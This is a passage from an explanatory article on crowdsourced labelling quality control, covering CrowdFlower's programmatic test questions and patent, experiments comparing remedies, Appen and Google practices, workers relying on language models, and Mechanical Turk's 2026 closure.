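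Pyrite also supplies test questions whose answers are rare in the data. If only 5% of addresses are wrong, an owner would have to check about 1,000 entries to find 50 test questions with the answer no. A program can make them by introducing errors into 50 correct entries.

But a trust score from a set with this many wrong addresses doesn't measure how accurate a worker is on ordinary entries. Suppose a worker recognises 98% of right addresses but only 40% of wrong ones, in a job where a tenth of the addresses are wrong. This worker is right on 92% of ordinary entries, but has an expected score of 69% on a test set that is half pyrite, just below a minimum of 70%. A directory publisher who mainly wants to find wrong addresses may still be glad to lose this worker.

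### CrowdFlower's two experiments

Oleson and colleagues first tried programmatic test questions on 9,659 business listings. Workers had to check each business's name against its website and correct it if the two differed. CrowdFlower ran the job once without test questions, once with handmade ones and once with programmatic ones, then checked 100 of the combined answers from each run. Accuracy was 88% without test questions and 99% with either kind.

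The 11-point gain is unlikely to be due to chance in which units the company checked. The tie between handmade and programmatic questions is less certain, because 99 correct answers out of 100 could come from a true accuracy anywhere from about 95% to nearly 100%. More importantly, the experiment didn't test pyrite, because its programmatic questions were unaltered units on which workers had agreed in earlier runs.

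The second experiment used 22,000 of the 500,000 listings, and workers judged whether each web address was correct. The company began with ten handmade test questions and added programmatic ones over several rounds, for a total of 511. (The patent gives the final number of test questions as 22,000, apparently a confusion with the number of listings.) Overall accuracy was 92.2%. For the job without test questions, the 2011 paper on the method gives 83% in its table and 85% in its text, so the improvement was about nine or seven points.

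This is better evidence that test questions help than that more of them help. Most of the spot checks covered only 100 units, so differences between rounds are weak evidence of a change in quality. Two rounds of equal quality would differ by at least five points by chance, as 89% and 94% do, about a quarter of the time. Returning workers may also have improved with practice as the set grew. No run used 511 handmade questions, so it's unclear whether the programmatic ones were as good.

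The company's claim of a fiftyfold saving in manual work is based on comparing the ten handmade questions with all 511 that it used. This is fair only if the owner would otherwise have written all 511 by hand. Compared with 100, the upper end of Appen's recommended range, the saving would be tenfold. The figure also excludes the work of auditing mistakes and defining alterations, although a company can reuse that work in later jobs of the same kind.

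The larger set did let each person do more work. With one test question on every ten-entry page and no repeats, a worker could judge 90 listings with a set of ten questions and 4,599 with a set of 511. Leaving aside the entry test, getting three judgments on each of 22,000 listings would take at least 734 workers with the smaller set and 15 with the larger. A client would want more than 15, so that no one person's mistakes affect too much of the data.

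Oleson and colleagues excluded subjective tasks, since a program can't reliably turn a right answer into a wrong one if people disagree about what is right. Comparing the altered item with the original can sometimes avoid this problem. In *Error Span Annotation* (2024), people scored machine translations, some with an extra error inserted, and rated the original above the altered version in 86% of cases. The test didn't require a correct score for either version, because the extra error was known to make the translation worse.

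### What the patent covers

CrowdFlower received US patent 8,554,605 on the method on 8 October 2013. It has 14 claims, seven for a method and seven for a system that carries it out. The main claim combines these elements:

- the program starts from a unit whose correct answer comes from agreement among workers;
- it changes the correct answer into an incorrect one, based on mistakes that workers often make;
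- a worker who doesn't know it is a test judges the altered unit, and the platform checks whether the worker spots the error;
- the platform limits how often a worker sees the same test questions, using a ratio that resembles the formula for the size of the set.

Other claims add contests, automatic explanations, and changes in how often a worker gets test questions.

A patent claim covers only methods that include all of its elements, so the main claim doesn't cover ordinary handmade test questions. It also doesn't cover altered units whose original answers came from an expert rather than from agreement among workers, or the unaltered programmatic gold that scored 99% in CrowdFlower's first experiment.

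## Independent tests and later labelling practice

CrowdFlower's own experiments compared jobs that used test questions with jobs that had no checks. They did not show whether another method would have worked as well, or whether the gain came from removing bad workers or from teaching the rest.

### Test questions against other remedies

In 2021, Hettiachchi and colleagues at Amazon tested five common quality-control methods on a task that didn't have yes-or-no answers. They asked Mechanical Turk workers to draw a box around every face in a photograph. The 140 photographs had between 1 and 14 faces each. Each box's score was the area it shared with the correct box, as a percentage of the total area the two covered. A missed face scored 0.

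| Version of the job | Average score |
|---|---|
| No remedy | 73.7 |
| Pay set in advance by the number of faces | 69.1 |
| Bonus afterwards for each correct face | 59.5 |
| Job split into small parts (two versions) | 71.7 and 67.5 |
| Workers add to one another's boxes | 55.6 |
| Test questions with feedback | 75.5 |
| Improved test questions with feedback | 79.3 |

Only test questions raised the score, at first by less than two points. One photograph in five was a test question, and after finishing it, workers saw the correct boxes alongside their own. The team warned people whose work was poor but didn't block them, and it kept all work except that of three obvious spammers across all versions. The gain therefore can't have come from removing low scorers, which is what CrowdFlower did. It came from the feedback and warnings, or from weak workers leaving on their own.

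The other remedies may have failed partly because of how the team set them up. The bonus version, for example, advertised only a few cents per photograph and paid the rest later, and the team suspected that people wouldn't work carefully for a promised bonus.

The improved version scored 5.6 points more than the job with no remedy, a relative gain of 7.5%. It tested workers often at the start, on photographs 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on, and later on one photograph in twenty. Workers who failed a test question got another immediately, and could be blocked after three failures in a row. They also saw their running accuracy at the top of the page and earned bonuses for reaching set levels. The new timing alone had raised the score only to 75.7. The team added the blocking, the bonuses and the accuracy display together, so nobody can tell which of them produced the rest of the gain.

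The timing of the test questions did matter for people who stayed a long time. Their work got worse as they went on if all the test questions came at the start, just as it did without test questions, but its quality held steady if the tests continued. This is a good reason to keep testing people after the quiz.

Every worker had already qualified for this kind of task, so the experiment shows more about teaching willing people than about catching cheats. Only 24 people worked on the version with no remedy, and the significance tests treated each piece of work, rather than each worker, as a separate observation. A few careful or careless workers could explain a gap of two points, though a gap of nearly six is harder to explain that way.

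### Whether announcing a test is enough

For *Is Quality Control Pointless?*, Krause, Hall and Caton recruited 269 people through CrowdFlower and sent them to the researchers' own website. The workers rated how similar two words were, answered questions or translated sentences. Each person worked under one of five conditions. Two judges rated the answers from 0 to 1 without knowing which condition each answer came from.

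| Condition | Average quality |
|---|---|
| No quality control | 0.63 |
| Announcement of an entry test that never came | 0.80 |
| Real entry test with an 80% pass mark | 0.79 |
| Entry test, then automatic feedback | 0.78 |
| Entry test, then feedback from a person | 0.79 |

Despite the paper's title, quality control made a large difference. Without any control, 22 of 52 workers had an average below 0.6, compared with 11 of 217 in the other four conditions combined. The choice of method made no detectable difference, and a bluff worked as well as a real test.

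Krause and colleagues concluded that people who expect to do badly avoid jobs that mention a test. The ratings fit that explanation, but they would look much the same if announcing a test made the same people try harder. The team also thought workers would soon realise there was no test, so the bluff is unsuitable for a long job.

None of the five conditions used CrowdFlower's method, because nobody was given hidden test questions during the work or was removed for getting them wrong. The experiment therefore can't show that such questions are useless. With about 50 people per condition, the team could also easily have missed a real difference of 0.04 between two methods.

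Differences in the workers and the feedback they received help reconcile the two experiments. Krause and colleagues began with an open crowd in which two workers in five did poor work when nobody checked, so discouraging those people had a large effect. The Amazon team began with people who had already passed a check, which left less room for improvement. Krause's workers learned at most that an answer was good or might need revision, while Amazon's saw exactly which faces they had missed. CrowdFlower's feedback, which includes the correct answer and a reason, is closer to Amazon's.

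Some of CrowdFlower's own 11-point gain may also have come from workers knowing the company was testing them. To find out what the test questions themselves add, a job's owner would need to compare a job that uses them with one that has only an entry test and one that has no checks.

### What researchers did with it

Many researchers used CrowdFlower to label data for their own studies and reported its quality figures, which need careful interpretation. In one language-processing job, experts wrote the test questions, and workers had to answer at least 70% of them correctly. The job took 15 hours and cost about $500, at one cent per judgment. The workers who remained at the end had scored 87% on the test questions.

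The 87% score on the test questions probably overstates the workers' accuracy, because the platform used the same questions to decide whom to keep, and workers who got lucky on them were more likely to stay. The platform also reported that 78% of judgments matched the combined answer to their question. Each judgment helps determine the combined answer, so this figure is not an independent check. If three people answer a yes-or-no question by flipping coins, 75% of their judgments will match the majority on average. Chance agreement is lower when there are more possible answers, so readers need to know how many answers and workers each question had to interpret the 78%.

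Mathews, Xie and He used CrowdFlower in *SemStyle* (2018) to evaluate a program that writes image captions in the style of romance novels. Workers judged how well a caption fitted its image, and whether it read like part of a story or a plain description. The researchers wrote test questions from clear examples and set the minimum accuracy at 70%. They revised or removed questions that workers consistently missed. As CrowdFlower's documentation advised, they also made new test questions from units on which all three workers had agreed.

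Each of these steps is sensible, but together they move the test set towards what the crowd already thinks. Questions on which workers agree replace those that most workers get wrong, so a trust score increasingly measures agreement with other workers. That may be close to what the researchers wanted for a question about how a caption reads to ordinary people, but in the directory job these steps would slowly remove every question about review pages.

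Mathews and colleagues also reported the share of judgments each answer received, rather than picking one answer per caption. This shows real disagreement that a single combined answer would hide.

*Crowdsourcing for Usability Testing* (Liu, Lease and colleagues, 2012) shows a limit of checking workers with known answers. The researchers, whose project received a $25 gift from CrowdFlower, asked 44 people to find facts on the website of a university's graduate school and comment on its design. The results arrived in under an hour and cost $23.41. After reading the answers, the researchers flagged 14 of the 44 people as spammers, including one who gave "7" as the minimum grade average for admission.

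Test questions would have been hard to write for this job because a wrong answer might be the website's fault. A worker who couldn't find the admission requirements, for example, may have discovered the kind of problem the researchers were looking for. They suggested asking for the first word on a page, which would prove that a worker had opened the site but not that the worker had made an effort. CrowdFlower also gave clients no way to refuse payment for poor work afterwards.

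Even so, the crowd found four of the seven major problems that five students had found in a laboratory, and two that the students had missed. The students already knew the site and had different tasks, so this isn't a direct comparison of the two methods.

### From CrowdFlower to other companies

The practice continued most clearly at Appen, which bought the company in 2019. Appen's *Quality Flow Test Questions* (2024) announced that test questions, a "signature feature" of its older tools, were now part of a newer one. In 2026 the new tool still had the quiz, the tests during paid work and the trust score, and workers could still contest test questions. The rule for workers who fall below the minimum accuracy is softer than before. The job's manager gets a message and decides whether to remove them and their work. This protects good workers who have had bad luck, but it depends on the manager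 looking at the evidence and not keeping everyone just to finish sooner.

Hettiachchi and colleagues and Krause and colleagues both cite the 2011 paper by Oleson and colleagues on programmatic gold. In their 2018 survey, *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing*, Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues named CrowdFlower, Mechanical Turk and Microworkers among the prominent marketplaces for small tasks. They wrote that many studies had found crowdsourcing platforms in general too weak to control quality or resist attacks.

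Google's March 2012 patent application, *Method and System for Identifying and Maintaining Gold Units*, addressed the same problem five months after CrowdFlower's. It describes known-answer checks as an established technique and focuses on producing the questions cheaply and keeping them fresh. The similar dates and vocabulary don't show that either company took the idea from the other, and the application doesn't show that Google used the method.

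In Google's design, a program waits until a unit has a few judgments, such as three, and checks how far they agree. It then uses the accuracy of the people who gave the most common answer to estimate the chance that the answer is correct. If the estimate is high enough, the unit becomes a test question. The program can retire a question after a set time or number of uses, which addresses CrowdFlower's problem with returning workers who had learned its questions.

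One formula the application names for the estimate is the "noisy-or" model. In its usual form, this gives the chance that at least one of the workers is right by their own skill:

confidence = 1 − (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × (1 − a₃),

where a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the three workers' accuracies. For three workers who are each right 80% of the time, that is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. If their errors are independent and yes and no are equally likely beforehand, the true figure is 98.5%, so the formula does little harm. But for three people who flip coins it gives 87.5%, when their shared answer is right only half the time. A program that used this formula would need to exclude weak workers first.

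The application also proposes to drop test questions that are too subjective. For a true-or-false question, the measure is

subjectiveness = 2 × the smaller of the two answers' shares.

The disagreement measure is 0 when all workers agree and 1 when they split evenly. If 60% of workers accept a review page as the bakery's own site and 40% reject it, the measure is 0.8, and the program may well discard the question even though the client's instructions settle the answer. The measure doesn't distinguish a matter of taste from a common mistake. It also misses a wrong stored answer when all workers give the same correct one, because their agreement makes the measure 0.

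In *Crowdsourcing Gold-HIT Creation at Scale* (2013), Abraham, Alonso and colleagues at Microsoft described known-answer tasks as common in industry and also wanted to create them automatically. They proposed adaptive exploration, in which a program uses the results so far to decide what to try next. Their experiments support the idea, but because they used a simplified model, they don't show how much work it would save in a real job.

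### Tasks with more than one good answer

Oleson and colleagues excluded subjective tasks from programmatic gold. Appen now recommends test questions for both objective and subjective work, including jobs in which people compare replies from a language model. The client labels some comparisons in advance with the expected "best answers" and mixes them in with the rest. According to Appen, a worker who consistently picks those answers is trustworthy. Appen sells the product it is giving advice about and offers no experiment to support that advice.

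The advice works when one reply is plainly better, for example because the other gets a fact wrong. When both are reasonable, a miss may only mean that the worker and the client have different tastes. If careful people agree with the client's choice 75% of the time on each question, about 22% of them would fail a ten-question quiz with a pass mark of 70%. Those who passed would tend to share the client's taste, so the finished labels would show more agreement than exists among people in general. That may suit a client that wants its own standard applied, but a client that wants to know what users prefer would have screened out some of the preferences it was trying to measure.

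When workers choose between only two replies, accepting both as correct doesn't help, because nobody could miss the question. The owner has to leave close comparisons out of the test set, so trust scores reflect only how workers do on easy ones.

Appen suggests that a golden set should match the composition of the data and have an even distribution of answers. These aims usually conflict, but for pairs of replies the owner can meet both by putting the better reply on the left in half of the test questions and half of the ordinary units.

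For free-text questions, Appen lets owners accept a typed answer that is close enough to the stored one, measured by how many words must be added, removed or replaced to turn one into the other. This works for a business name with a missing "Ltd" but works badly for sentences. "The bakery is open on Sundays" and "The bakery is not open on Sundays" differ by only one word, while two good translations of the same sentence may share very few.

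Krause and colleagues tried to judge free-text responses without stored answers. Two judges rated 90 responses per task by hand as good, acceptable or unacceptable, and the team trained a program to predict the rating from the time the worker took and the number of characters typed. Its predictions correlated with the judges' ratings at 0.71, compared with 0.85 between the two judges. The program could detect likely carelessness but did not assess the meaning of the text.

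### When a language model supplies the answer

When software couldn't answer CrowdFlower's questions, a correct answer to a test question was good evidence that a person had done the work. Language models can now answer many such questions, so a worker who relies on a model may earn a high trust score that measures the model's accuracy rather than the worker's.

When workers take labels from a model, the harm to a directory publisher may be small if the labels are correct, although the publisher could have bought them from the model for less. The larger risk is that three workers labelling the same units all rely on the same model. Their votes then carry no more information than one, as when workers copy each other. They agree on every unit, so the confidence score is always 1 and the platform has no reason to ask a fourth worker.

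The model's errors can also end up in test questions made from unanimous answers, just as the crowd's mistake about review pages could. Pyrite has a related weakness because it imitates common human mistakes. If a model makes different mistakes, a company has to audit the finished work again to find them.

Some clients want people's own reactions, such as which of two replies is better or whether a website is easy to use. Test questions can't show whether a worker asked a language model instead, because they check only whether an answer is right. Even a worker with a perfect score may be submitting the model's opinion. Time spent and answer length can't settle this either, because a worker can now submit long, fluent text without having written it.

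### The end of Mechanical Turk

Mechanical Turk, the open marketplace where much of this history took place, shut on 30 September 2026, 21 years after its launch. Amazon had stopped accepting new customers for it on 30 July, when it also closed two related services, SageMaker Ground Truth and Augmented AI, to new customers, according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"*. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) quoted the notice on the site, which mentioned only an "assessment" of Amazon's tools and services. Analysts pointed to workers who had moved to other labelling companies, such as Scale AI and Mercor.

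Some vendors offer an alternative to an open crowd by employing their own labellers and charging by the hour. In 2021, Hettiachchi and colleagues cited iMerit, which charged $6.12 an hour per worker through Amazon's labelling service. Hourly pay removes the reward for rushing. But the researchers warned that these vendors may still set quotas for their staff, as call centres do, and so bring back the pressure to rush. Clients therefore still have reason to mix in questions with known answers.

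Mechanical Turk's closure also makes earlier results harder to check. Hettiachchi and colleagues tested their remedies on Mechanical Turk workers, as did Bragg and colleagues with their program for deciding when to test workers. Other researchers can repeat these experiments elsewhere, but no longer with the same pool of workers, so a different result could be due to the different workers as easily as to the method.
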